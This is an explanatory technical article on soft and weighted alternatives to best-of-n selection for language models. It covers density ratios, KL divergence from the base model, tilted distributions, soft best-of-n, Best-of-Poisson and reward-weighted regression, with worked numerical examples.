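# Soft and weighted alternatives to best-of-n selection

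## Best-of-n selection and the idea of weighting samples

Best-of-n selection is a method for getting better output from a language model. A developer samples n responses to the same prompt, scores each and keeps only the highest-scoring one, either as the answer or as an example for further training. Softer methods start from the same scored samples but can use responses other than the top one. They draw a response at random with odds that favour high scores, train on every response with a weight that depends on its score, or keep every response that scores above a cut-off.

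Best-of-n selection uses two models. The base model is the language model that generates the responses, before any selection or further training. It defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. The reward model is a separate model trained to score a response to a given prompt with a single number, where a higher number means a better response. The score may reflect human preferences or, as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes, correctness on mathematics and coding tasks.

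The score stands in for a quality that is harder to measure, such as helpfulness or factual accuracy, the examples given in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*. Checking either one takes careful human work, so developers train a reward model to predict the human verdict and then optimise the predicted score. This score is the proxy reward, and the quality it stands in for is the true reward. Selecting for a higher proxy reward can eventually lower the true reward, a pattern known as overoptimization. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, and found that the proxy reward of the selected response kept rising with n while accuracy peaked and then fell.

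### Answers and training data

Answering with best-of-n requires only samples and scores, so a company that rents a model through an interface, with no access to its parameters, can still use it. Each answer requires n generations. One early success was WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web. OpenAI reports that picking the best of 64 attempts beat a version trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps in part because 64 attempts visited many more websites. Even picking the best of four significantly increased human preference for the answers, according to OpenAI. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often rely on related techniques.

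The other use is to make training data. A developer runs best-of-n over a large set of prompts and fine-tunes the model on the selected answers, in the hope that a single sample from the new model will be about as good as the best of n from the old one. Practitioners usually call this rejection sampling, although OpenAI uses the same name for best-of-n when it is used to answer prompts. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) is a well-documented case. In each round, the developers sampled several answers per prompt from their most recent model, scored them with their best reward model and fine-tuned on the top answer. They sampled only from the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller ones on its selected answers. To estimate the potential gain, they plotted the maximum and median reward among up to 100 samples. The maximum kept rising as the number of samples grew, while the median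 stayed flat.

Successful implementations have sampled 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The book also describes two ways of choosing winners, using an example of five prompts with four responses each. The first takes the top response for each prompt. The second takes the five highest scores overall, which include two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best response scores only 0.6. Because the second compares scores across prompts, it can leave out a prompt whose scores are low simply because it is hard. Below, best-of-n always means taking the top response for each prompt.

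### What hard selection gives up

Best-of-n is a hard rule that gives all the weight to the highest-scoring response. With n = 16, the developer generates and scores sixteen responses and then discards fifteen. A user who wants one answer may not mind. The waste is more serious for training data, because a response that scores slightly below the winner is probably a good example too, and it took as much compute to produce.

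Best-of-n also has only one control over the strength of selection, the whole number n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) points out that this control is coarse. No setting lies between n = 1, which is the base model itself, and n = 2. The same number determines how many responses must be generated and scored. A developer who already has 64 scored responses can select gently among them only by ignoring most of them.

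Best-of-n selects only the top-scoring response, so it treats a lead of 0.001 the same as a lead of 1, even when the reward model's typical error is far larger than 0.001. Picking the maximum of noisy scores also favours responses whose scores happen to be too high, and adding candidates makes such a response more likely to appear.

### Selection as reweighting

A selection rule looks like a procedure, a matter of sampling, scoring and picking. It is often easier to study as a change to the base model's probabilities. Run best-of-n on one prompt many times and the returned responses follow a new distribution, in which some responses are more common than under the base model and others rarer. The density ratio of a response is the factor by which its probability has changed:

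new probability = base probability × density ratio.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, observe that best-of-n and most methods for training a model towards higher reward fit this form, with a density ratio that depends only on the response's score for that prompt and never falls as the score rises. Two rules can then be compared by their curves of density ratio against score. For instance, a rule that keeps only the top quarter of responses has a ratio of 4 for responses in that quarter and 0 for the rest.

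The curve for best-of-n is simplest in terms of a response's score percentile, u, which is the share of the base model's responses to the same prompt that score lower. A response at u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of the base model's responses. Suppose for now that scores are continuous, so that no two responses tie. Then u is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base model, whatever the distribution of raw scores. A tenth of the base model's responses have u between 0 and 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on.

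This is the starting point from which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work out best-of-n's output distribution. Sampling n responses amounts to drawing n independent uniform numbers, and best-of-n keeps the largest. The largest falls below a value u only if all n of them do, which has probability u^n. The derivative of u^n gives the density of the winner's percentile, n·u^(n−1). Since the base model's density is 1 everywhere, this is also the density ratio:

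density ratio of best-of-n = n·u^(n−1).

For n = 4 the ratio is 4u³. A response at the top becomes four times as likely, a median response half as likely, and one at the 20th percentile about one-thirtieth as likely. The probability is unchanged near u = 0.63. For any n, a response can become at most n times as likely, however high its score.

The winner's mean percentile is the integral of u·n·u^(n−1) from 0 to 1, which equals n/(n+1). This is also the win rate of best-of-n, the chance that its choice outscores a fresh sample from the base model. Counting the fresh sample, there are n + 1 samples, each equally likely to score highest, so the highest is among best-of-n's candidates with probability n/(n+1). Returns diminish quickly. Going from one sample to four raises the mean percentile from 0.5 to 0.8, while going from 16 to 64 raises it only from 0.94 to 0.98.

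The formula doesn't require the probability that the base model assigns to a response, which commercial interfaces often don't provide. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore estimate a response's density ratio by drawing extra samples from the base model and counting how many score lower. If 90 out of 100 do, u is about 0.9 and the ratio under best-of-4 is about 2.9.

### Distance from the base model

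Stronger selection moves the output further from the base model. The usual measure of this shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the density ratio averaged over responses from the new distribution. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Developers want it small because they expect a model that stays close to its base to largely keep the base's other capabilities, as Beirami and colleagues explain.

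The same paper contains an example small enough to work by hand. Let the base model have only two possible responses, one better than the other, each with probability 1/2. Best-of-2 returns the worse response only if both samples are the worse one, so its probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4. The density ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, and the divergence is

3/4 · log 1.5 + 1/4 · log 0.5 ≈ 0.13 nats.

As n grows, the better response's probability, 1 − (1/2)^n, approaches 1, and its density ratio approaches 2. Because the probability cannot exceed 1, the divergence approaches but cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats.

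For continuous scores the calculation runs through percentiles. The logarithm of the density ratio is log n + (n−1)·log u. Under best-of-n the average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence comes to

KL of best-of-n = log n − (n−1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues showed that this expression is in general only an upper bound on the divergence of best-of-n for language models, though many papers had used it as the exact value. A language model's responses are discrete, so the same response can appear twice among the n samples, and the second copy adds no new option. The table compares the formula with the exact values for the two-response model.

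| n | Mean percentile, continuous scores | KL, continuous scores (nats) | KL, two equally likely responses (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 3.17 | 0.69 |

How much this matters depends on the prompt. If no single response has probability above δ, the formula overestimates how far best-of-n is from the base model by at most 2n(n−1)δ. For a prompt that invites a long answer, δ is tiny. If it is one in a million and n = 16, the error is below 0.0005 nats. The formula is poor for short factual questions with one-word answers. When Beirami and colleagues put "What is the capital of France?" to Gemma 9B, a small open model from Google, the formula was already loose at n of around 20.

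The table also shows that n gives only coarse control over the divergence. The weakest selection, n = 2, gives a divergence of 0.19 nats, and the next step, n = 3, gives 0.43. The formula is defined for fractional n, but there is no obvious way to sample from the resulting distribution. For large n, the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples per prompt, by OpenAI's estimate.

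### The tilted distribution

Best-of-n is one curve among many, and it is natural to ask which curve buys the most reward for a given distance from the base model. One way to pose the question is to put a price on divergence. Write p for the base distribution, q for a candidate new distribution and r for the score, and look for the q that maximises

expected reward under q − T · KL(q, p),

where KL(q, p) is the divergence of q from p and T, the temperature, is the price per nat. This is the standard objective for training language models on human preferences by reinforcement learning, and it has an exact solution, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives in full. A shorter route begins with a guess at the answer. Multiply each base probability by exp(r/T) and divide by whatever constant Z makes the total equal 1:

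tilted probability = base probability × exp(r/T) / Z.

Z is the average of exp(r/T) under the base model. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = T·log(tilted/base) + T·log Z. Put this in place of r in the objective, and the base probabilities cancel, leaving

T·log Z − T · KL(q, tilted).

The first term does not depend on q. The second subtracts a divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when q is the tilted distribution. The tilted distribution is therefore the unique maximiser. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) state this result with the technical conditions it needs in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. No distribution with the same KL divergence has a higher expected reward, because it would then also score higher on the objective.

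*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the same formula as an instance of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On that reading, training with a KL penalty is an attempt to approximate a known target distribution.

The temperature T sets how sharply the weights favour high scores. A very large T makes exp(r/T) nearly equal for all responses, which leaves the base model almost unchanged, while a T near zero puts almost all the probability on the highest-scoring response that the base model can produce. In the two-response example, with scores of 1 and 0, a T of about 0.91 makes the better response three times as likely as the worse one, as best-of-2 does. T is separate from the sampling temperature that controls randomness when a language model generates text. Lambert's textbook writes β for T, while other authors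 use β for 1/T.

Best-of-n's ratio depends only on rank, so it stays the same if every score is doubled. In the tilted distribution, doubling every score has the same effect as halving T. Since n·u^(n−1) equals n·exp((n−1)·log u), best-of-n is itself a tilt, with log u in place of the reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for continuous scores the two distributions are identical if and only if the score is a constant plus T·(n−1)·log u. Such scores have a ceiling, with most responses bunched not far below it and a thinning tail beneath them. There is no reason to expect real reward models' scores to have exactly this distribution, so best-of-n generally gets somewhat less proxy reward than the tilted distribution with the same divergence.

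The tilted distribution is hard to use in practice because computing Z would mean scoring every response the base model could give, which nobody can do. A developer has only a handful of samples and their scores.

### Four responses

For example, a reward model might score four responses to one prompt at 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Their true percentiles in the base model's output are unknown, but their ranks give rough estimates. On average, the best of four samples falls at the 80th percentile, and the others at the 60th, 40th and 20th. Weights within one batch also differ from density ratios. Best-of-4 gives the top response here a weight of 1 and the others 0. The smooth curve 4u³, where u is the percentile, appears only over many batches, because a response that wins in one batch can lose in another.

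Hard selection keeps the response that scored 1.0 and discards the other three. Soft selection draws one of the four at random with probability proportional to exp(r/T), so the response that scored 1.0 is the most likely to be chosen, and the one that scored 0.8 is almost as likely unless T is small. Weighting trains on all four and multiplies each response's contribution to the training loss by a weight that increases with its score. Filtering sets a cut-off, say 0.4, and trains equally on the responses that scored 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5.

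## Soft best-of-n sampling

Soft best-of-n changes only the last step of best-of-n, the choice among the scored responses. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* sets out the procedure as follows:

1. Sample n responses independently from the base model.
2. Score each one and compute its weight, exp(r/T).
3. Divide each weight by the sum of all n weights, and draw one response with the resulting probabilities.

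Take the four responses that scored 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and let T = 0.25. Their weights are 54.6, 24.5, 7.4 and 1.5, which add up to 88.0, so their probabilities are 0.62, 0.28, 0.08 and 0.02. The expected score of the draw is 0.89, compared with 1.0 for best-of-4 and 0.6 for a draw that ignores the scores. Other temperatures give other probabilities for the same four responses:

| T | Scored 1.0 | Scored 0.8 | Scored 0.5 | Scored 0.1 | Expected score |
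|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.61 |

As T approaches zero, the top response's probability approaches 1 and the rule becomes best-of-n. As T grows, all four probabilities approach 1/4. Picking one of several independent samples without regard to score is the same as drawing a single sample, so the output distribution approaches that of the base model, whatever n is. Because T varies continuously between these limits, a developer who already has 64 scored responses can select among all of them while favoring high scores as weakly as they like.

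The odds of selecting one response over another depend only on the difference between their scores. At T = 0.25, a response that scores 0.2 higher than another is exp(0.8), or about 2.2, times as likely to be selected, while one that scores 0.001 higher is only 1.004 times as likely.

Li, Jelassi and colleagues (2024) used the same rule to draw one of k samples in *Q-Probe*, shortly before the rule was given its name. They scored each sample with a small linear function of the language model's embedding of the prompt and response. This function took only seconds to train.

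### The same rule as added noise

A developer can make the draw without computing probabilities, by adding random noise to each score and choosing the response with the highest total. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes this version. The noise is T·G, where G is drawn separately for each response from the standard Gumbel distribution. A computer can generate G as −log(−log U), where U is a uniform random number between 0 and 1.

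The response with the largest r + T·G also has the smallest (−log U)/exp(r/T). Since −log U has an exponential distribution, each of these values is distributed like the waiting time for a random event that occurs at rate exp(r/T). The probability that a given response's event occurs first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the probability that soft best-of-n assigns to that response.

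At T = 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, which is larger than the gap of 0.2 between the top two responses in the example. If only those two are compared, the lower-scoring one is selected 31% of the time. As T falls to zero, the noise disappears and the method becomes best-of-n.

Aminian and colleagues also derive the probabilities as those that maximise the expected score plus T times the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the n candidates. The tilted distribution solves the same problem for the base model's whole output, so soft best-of-n applies the same kind of tilt to the batch.

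### Why a finite batch only approximates the tilted distribution

The tilted distribution divides a response's weight by Z, the average weight under the base model. Soft best-of-n instead divides it by the average weight in the batch, which includes the response's own weight. A high-scoring response raises this average, so it comes up less often than it would under the tilted distribution.

In the model with two equally likely responses, the tilted distribution at T of about 0.91 gives the better response a probability of 3/4. Soft best-of-2 selects it less often. A quarter of the batches contain only the better response and a quarter only the worse one, so the weights make no difference there. In the remaining half, the better response has three times the weight of the other and is selected with probability 3/4. Its overall probability is therefore 1/4 + 1/2 · 3/4 = 0.625. This rises to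 0.69 with n = 4 and 0.74 with n = 16.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives the exact output distribution for any n. Write w for a response's weight and W for the total weight of the other n − 1 responses in its batch. Then

density ratio of soft best-of-n = average of n·w / (w + W),

where the average runs over random choices of the other responses. Given that a response is in the batch, soft best-of-n picks it with probability w/(w + W), and the factor n counts the positions that it could occupy. Since w/(w + W) is never more than 1, a response can become at most n times as likely as before, just as under best-of-n. The corresponding ratio for the tilted distribution, w/Z, can be far higher when T is small and good responses are rare.

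Li and colleagues use an exact alternative for comparison. It samples one response at a time and accepts each with probability w/M, where w is the response's weight and M is a number at least as large as any possible weight, stopping at the first acceptance. The accepted response follows the tilted distribution exactly, but the number of attempts is random and averages M/Z. Soft best-of-n only approximates that distribution, but it fixes the number of samples in advance, so the developer can generate them in parallel and knows how much compute they will take.

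### How fast the approximation improves

The first convergence theorem in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds the divergence of the tilted distribution from soft best-of-n. This measures how far the method is from its target, a different quantity from its distance to the base model. The bound is

KL(tilted, soft best-of-n) ≤ log(1 + CV²/n),

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the weights under the base model divided by their mean. The proof replaces W in the exact formula with its average, (n − 1)·Z, which can only lower the result. It follows that the tilted distribution's ratio exceeds that of soft best-of-n by at most a factor of 1 + (w/Z − 1)/n. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the tilted distribution leads to the bound, which for large n shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

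If all scores lie between 0 and 1, CV² is at most sinh²(1/(2T)), whatever the distribution of scores. That yields a simple condition: the divergence is at most ε if

T ≥ 1/log(1 + 4nε).

For n = 16 and ε = 0.1, T must be about 0.5 or higher. With the same ε, the condition requires 134 samples at T = 0.25 and about 55,000 at T = 0.1. For any fixed n, the condition fails as T approaches zero, so it does not guarantee that best-of-n itself is near a tilted distribution.

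A second theorem, also for scores between 0 and 1, bounds how far the expected score of soft best-of-n falls below that of the tilted distribution. The shortfall is at most a fraction M/(M + n) of the tilted distribution's expected score, where M is now exp(1/T)/Z − 1. For scores with thin tails but no fixed range, the paper proves only a slower rate, 1/√n.

The paper also argues that the 1/n rate for the divergence cannot be improved, but its own two-outcome example contradicts this. With the weights above and n = 4, its formula gives a divergence of 0.0625 nats, but the exact value is 0.008. Increasing n to 16 cuts the exact value about twentyfold, to 0.0004, whereas a 1/n rate would cut it fourfold. The errors in the individual probabilities shrink like 1/n, but they cancel to first order in the divergence because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. The remaining divergence shrinks like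 1/n², so the upper bound is valid but loose.

### An example with three outcomes

The same paper compares best-of-n and soft best-of-n on a base model with three possible responses. Their probabilities are 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The benchmark is the optimal frontier, which is the highest expected reward achievable at each KL divergence from the base model. The tilted distributions achieve this reward. Best-of-n stays clearly below the frontier until n reaches about 50.

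Best-of-2 obtains only about two-thirds of the gain in expected reward that is possible at its divergence of 0.084 nats. It raises the expected reward from the base model's 0.086 to 0.145, while the tilted distribution with the same divergence reaches 0.174. Best-of-2 falls short because it uses only the ranks of the responses. It makes the middle response 1.7 times as likely as under the base model and the top one 1.95 times, although the middle response is hardly better than the worst. The tilted distribution makes the middle response only 1.07 times as likely and the top one about 3.1 times.

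Soft best-of-2 with T = 0.5 lies almost exactly on the frontier, with an expected reward of 0.113 at a divergence of 0.010 nats. It makes better use of its divergence than best-of-2, but its expected reward is lower. A soft draw cannot score higher than the best sample in its batch, so softening never raises the proxy reward for a given n. Moving further along the frontier requires both more samples and a lower temperature.

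### Distance from the base model

For best-of-n, the formula log n − (n−1)/n limits the divergence from the base model. Aminian and colleagues prove a counterpart for soft best-of-n with scores between 0 and 1:

KL of soft best-of-n ≤ log( n / (1 + (n−1)·exp(−1/T)) ).

The expression inside the logarithm is the density ratio in the most extreme case, where one response scores 1 and the rest of its batch scores 0. No response can have a higher ratio, so the average log ratio is at most the logarithm of this one. The bound correctly falls to zero as T grows. As T approaches zero, it becomes log n, which the authors acknowledge is looser than the best-of-n formula. At n = 16, log n is 2.77 nats, while the best-of-n formula gives 1.84 nats.

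At moderate temperatures the bound is looser still. For n = 16 and T = 0.5 it comes to 1.66 nats. To see how far off that is, suppose that the scores are percentiles. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, calculate the tilted distribution's divergence for this case. Writing b for 1/T, it is

b·exp(b)/(exp(b) − 1) − 1 − log((exp(b) − 1)/b),

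or 0.15 nats at T = 0.5. By the convergence theorem, soft best-of-16 is within 0.02 nats of that tilted distribution. The bound is about ten times too high because it treats every draw as the extreme case. It is of little use for estimating how far a particular setting moves the output, although Aminian and colleagues also analyse the loss of true reward when the proxy is wrong.

### The scale of the scores

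The temperature enters the rule only through r/T, so the effect of a given T depends on the scale of the scores. If another reward model gave the four responses scores of 10, 8, 5 and 1, the rule would pick the top one 99.97% of the time at T = 0.25. If the scores were 0.10, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.01, the same T would produce probabilities of 0.29, 0.27, 0.24 and 0.20.

*Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) presents QAlign, which also aims at the tilted distribution, but does so by repeatedly rewriting part of a response and accepting or rejecting each change according to its score. Faria and Smith tuned the temperature on 128 mathematics problems so that QAlign accepted about half of its proposed changes. This gave T = 1 for one reward model and T = 0.5 for another. The lower temperature doesn't by itself mean that selection was harsher.

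The spread of scores can also vary from prompt to prompt under a single reward model. A fixed T then selects strongly where the scores are far apart and barely at all where they are close together. Best-of-n adjusts to the spread automatically. Faria and Smith show that if scores are roughly normal with standard deviation σ, best-of-n approximates a tilted distribution whose temperature is proportional to σ. Their formula gives a temperature of about 0.62σ for n = 16 and 0.45σ for n = 64.

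One remedy is to replace each score with its percentile. Aminian and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each prompt to estimate the percentiles, and Khalaf and colleagues make the same conversion. Any transformation of the scores that preserves their order leaves the percentiles unchanged. The temperature then has the same meaning for every prompt and reward model. In the limit of large n, it gives:

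| T, percentile scores | Mean percentile | KL from base model (nats) | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 2.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 4.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 20 |

Percentiles also make the tilted distribution easier to approximate. The condition that required 55,000 samples at T = 0.1 has to cover the worst distribution of scores, such as one in which nearly all responses score 0 and very few score 1. Percentile scores are always uniform, so about 40 samples are enough to lower the bound on the divergence to 0.1 nats.

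Percentiles discard the size of the differences between scores. With the rank-based estimates for the four responses, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the probabilities at T = 0.25 are 0.57, 0.26, 0.12 and 0.05. They would be the same if the raw scores were nearly tied at 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, whereas using those raw scores directly at this temperature would give each response a probability of about a quarter. Raw scores are the better choice if the gaps between them are informative and the scale is stable across prompts. If the scale drifts, or only the order of the scores is trustworthy, percentiles are safer.

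### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n has two parameters, n and T. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which has only one parameter, μ, and runs ordinary best-of-n with a random n. For each prompt, the developer draws a whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1 so that there is always at least one sample, and returns the highest-scoring of that many responses. The average number of samples is μ + 1. Because μ can take any positive value, the developer can vary the strength of selection continuously, including between the strengths given by n = 1 and n = 2.

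The output distribution follows from the same argument as for best-of-n. The guaranteed sample falls below percentile u with probability u, and the Poisson number of extra samples all do so with probability exp(−μ(1−u)). Multiplying the two and taking the derivative gives

density ratio of Best-of-Poisson = (μu + 1)·exp(μ(u − 1)).

The exponential factor is a tilt of the percentile with T = 1/μ, and the factor in front of it changes slowly by comparison, so the result is close to a true tilted distribution. Khalaf and colleagues compare the two at the same mean percentile and report that the divergence of Best-of-Poisson is at most 0.007 nats higher, but their formulas imply a maximum difference of only about 0.0007 nats.

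For example, to reach a mean percentile of 0.8, the tilted distribution needs a divergence of 0.617 nats, Best-of-Poisson 0.618 and best-of-4 0.636. Best-of-Poisson needs slightly less divergence than best-of-4 but more samples, 4.7 on average. Its main advantage is that it can be adjusted continuously. It nearly matches the tilted distribution only when the percentile itself is the reward. Because it uses only ranks, it can fall short of the frontier when the size of the raw scores matters, for the same reason as best-of-2 in the three-outcome example.

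Soft best-of-n is the more natural choice for a developer who already has a fixed batch of scored responses, because it can use all of them at any temperature. Best-of-Poisson suits a developer who hasn't generated the responses yet. Khalaf and colleagues also offer HedgeTune, a procedure that uses a sample of true rewards to set the parameters of either method.

### Why selecting whole long responses is inefficient

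Every method so far selects among complete responses. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* uses a simplified model to show how this becomes harder as responses grow longer. In the model, a response consists of m independent pieces, and its reward is the average of their rewards, which are each between 0 and 1. In a long response, the good and bad pieces largely cancel out, so nearly all long responses have about the same reward. The chance that a response's reward exceeds the mean across responses by ε or more is at most exp(−2mε²), so best-of-n needs on the order of exp(2mε²) samples to gain ε. A gain of 0.1 takes about 7 samples with 100 pieces, but about 22,000 with 500.

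Selecting piece by piece avoids the problem. Suppose a response has 100 pieces, each equally likely to be good or bad. Generating each piece twice and keeping the better version gives 75 good pieces on average, and it generates only as much text as two whole responses. Best-of-n on whole responses would need an n of at least 270,000 to do as well.

Softening the selection doesn't help. Tilting a whole response at temperature T is mathematically the same as tilting each piece at temperature m·T, so in principle both routes lead to the same distribution. In this example, the tilted distribution with 75 good pieces is 0.13 nats per piece from the base model, or 13 nats in total. Soft best-of-n can make no response more than n times as likely, which keeps its divergence at or below log n. It would need more than 400,000 samples to get that far. The convergence theorem asks for even more, because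 CV² for the whole response is (1 + c²)^m − 1, where c is the coefficient of variation for a single piece. Here c² is 0.25, and n must be large compared with 1.25^100, about five billion. (The paper prints c^(2m) in place of this expression. That version would shrink with length whenever c is below 1, but the exponential growth it describes is real.)

Real text isn't made of independent pieces, and the paper says that real rewards are almost certainly not additive, so the numbers don't show how many samples a real task needs. Piecewise selection also has to run the reward model at every step, and the model must be able to judge unfinished responses. Models that score each step of a chain of reasoning come closest to this.

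QAlign is an intermediate method that needs only a reward model for complete responses. As Faria and Smith describe it, the method picks a random position in the current response and has the base model regenerate everything after it. It accepts the new version with probability exp(change in score/T), multiplied by the old length over the new length and capped at 1. With enough steps, the distribution of responses converges to the tilted distribution. The base model must be able to continue a given text, but the method doesn't need access to its probabilities. But because each new version keeps the opening of the last one, it can take many steps to reach a substantially different answer.

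## Training on all samples with reward weights

Instead of sampling n responses for every answer, a developer can pay for the samples once, by training the model to produce high-scoring responses on its own. Reward-weighted regression does this in three steps:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current model.
2. Score each response and convert the score into a weight that is never negative, such as exp(r/T).
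3. Adjust the model's parameters to maximise the sum, over all responses, of weight × log(the model's probability of the response).

With equal weights, the third step is ordinary fine-tuning. For the four responses that scored 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, dividing each exponential weight by their total gives the probability that soft best-of-4 would pick that response. The weighted sum is therefore the average log-probability of a soft best-of-4 pick. Training on all four responses has the same target as training on one soft best-of-4 pick per prompt, but without the noise from random selection.

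### Origins

The method is older than language models. In 1989 Geoffrey Hinton described the relative payoff procedure, a learning rule that does not follow a gradient. *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1997) showed that under certain conditions the procedure is guaranteed to raise the average reward, even though it can change the parameters a lot in one step. The proof maps the procedure onto expectation-maximization (EM), a general method for fitting models with unobserved quantities.

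Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, extended the idea to robot arms. An arm had to learn which motor commands would move its hand as required with the least effort. The commands were normally distributed around a linear function of the inputs, so the third step became a weighted linear regression with an exact solution, which is why the method is called reward-weighted regression. A simulated arm with three joints learned to follow a figure of eight after about two hours of training, and one with seven joints took about six hours.

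Peters and Schaal used exponential weights and reset the temperature in every round to the weighted average cost of the sampled commands. As the arm improved and costs fell, the temperature fell too, so the weights kept separating good commands from slightly better ones. In a one-dimensional example, this made learning four times as fast. (Their printed weight is exp(−τr), which falls as r rises, so r in that formula has to be read as a cost.)

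### Reward as the probability of success

The EM derivation begins with scores between 0 and 1. Treat a response's score as the probability that the response succeeds, so that a response scoring 0.8 succeeds 80% of the time. The model's overall chance of success is then its expected reward:

J = sum over responses of (model's probability × r).

Maximising expected reward now means maximising the probability of success, with the response that led to it unobserved. EM handles problems with unobserved variables by alternating two steps.

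The E-step works out which response probably led to a success. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response given success is

current probability × r / J.

The M-step chooses new parameters that maximise the average log-probability of responses drawn from this distribution. A developer can estimate that average by sampling from the current model and weighting each sample by r, which makes the M-step reward-weighted regression with linear weights.

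The guarantee follows in two lines. Write J_new and J_old for the expected reward after and before the update. Their ratio is

J_new / J_old = average of (new probability / old probability),

where the average runs over responses drawn from the E-step's distribution. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

log J_new ≥ log J_old + average of log(new probability / old probability).

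The last term is zero if the model is left unchanged. The M-step maximizes this term over the parameters, so the term cannot be negative and expected reward cannot fall. With a finite sample, the averages are only estimates, so the guarantee is approximate.

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound of this kind for language models when a response either succeeds or fails. Fine-tuning on the successes maximises a lower bound on expected reward, and the bound gets looser as the trained model moves away from the one that generated the data. This is a reason to draw fresh samples regularly.

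The same proof covers exponential weights, because dividing exp(r/T) by its largest possible value turns it into a probability. However, the guarantee then applies to the average of exp(r/T) rather than the average of r. When the model cannot give the best response every time, a low temperature therefore favours occasional excellent responses over consistently good ones. For example, responses that always score 0.6 have a higher average score than an even mix of 1.0 and 0.1, which averages 0.55. But at T = 0.25 their average weight is 11, while that of the mix is 28, so exponential weighting favours the mix.

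### Repeated rounds

If the model can fit its target exactly, one round with linear weights multiplies each response's probability by its reward r and renormalises. After k rounds, the distribution is proportional to the base distribution times r^k. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, derive this formula for decisions made in a single step, such as choosing a whole response. They show that the process converges to the best response that the base model gives nonzero probability. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) had already proved convergence in the limit, and Brun and Sun add explicit bounds on the number of rounds.

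Suppose the four responses are the only ones the base model can give, each with probability 1/4. One round raises the expected reward from 0.60 to 0.79, and a second raises it to 0.86. Brun and Sun's bound guarantees that 26 rounds are enough to come within 0.01 of the maximum, but by the exact formula only 14 are needed. Progress slows because the top two responses have similar rewards, so each round multiplies the odds of the better one over the other by only 1.25.

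Exponential weights accumulate in the same way. After k rounds at temperature T, the target is the base distribution times exp(k·r/T), which is the tilted distribution at temperature T/k. Five rounds at T = 1 have the same target as one round at T = 0.2. A developer who keeps T fixed therefore selects more strongly with each round, relative to the original base model.

### A projection of the tilted distribution

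With exponential weights, there is a second derivation that doesn't need the idea of success. The tilted distribution is the ideal target, but the developer can only choose among the distributions that the model's parameters can produce. It is natural to look for the closest one, in the sense of the smallest

KL(tilted, model) = average of log(tilted probability / model probability),

with the average taken over responses from the tilted distribution. The tilted probability does not depend on the model's parameters, so minimising this divergence means maximising the average of log(model probability) over tilted responses. That average equals an average over the base model with each response weighted by exp(r/T)/Z, where Z is the average weight, so the developer needs samples only from the base model. The problem becomes

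maximise the average over base samples of (exp(r/T)/Z) × log(model probability),

which is reward-weighted regression again. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, use this argument for simulated characters and describe it as a projection onto the policies that the network can represent. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, apply it to language models.

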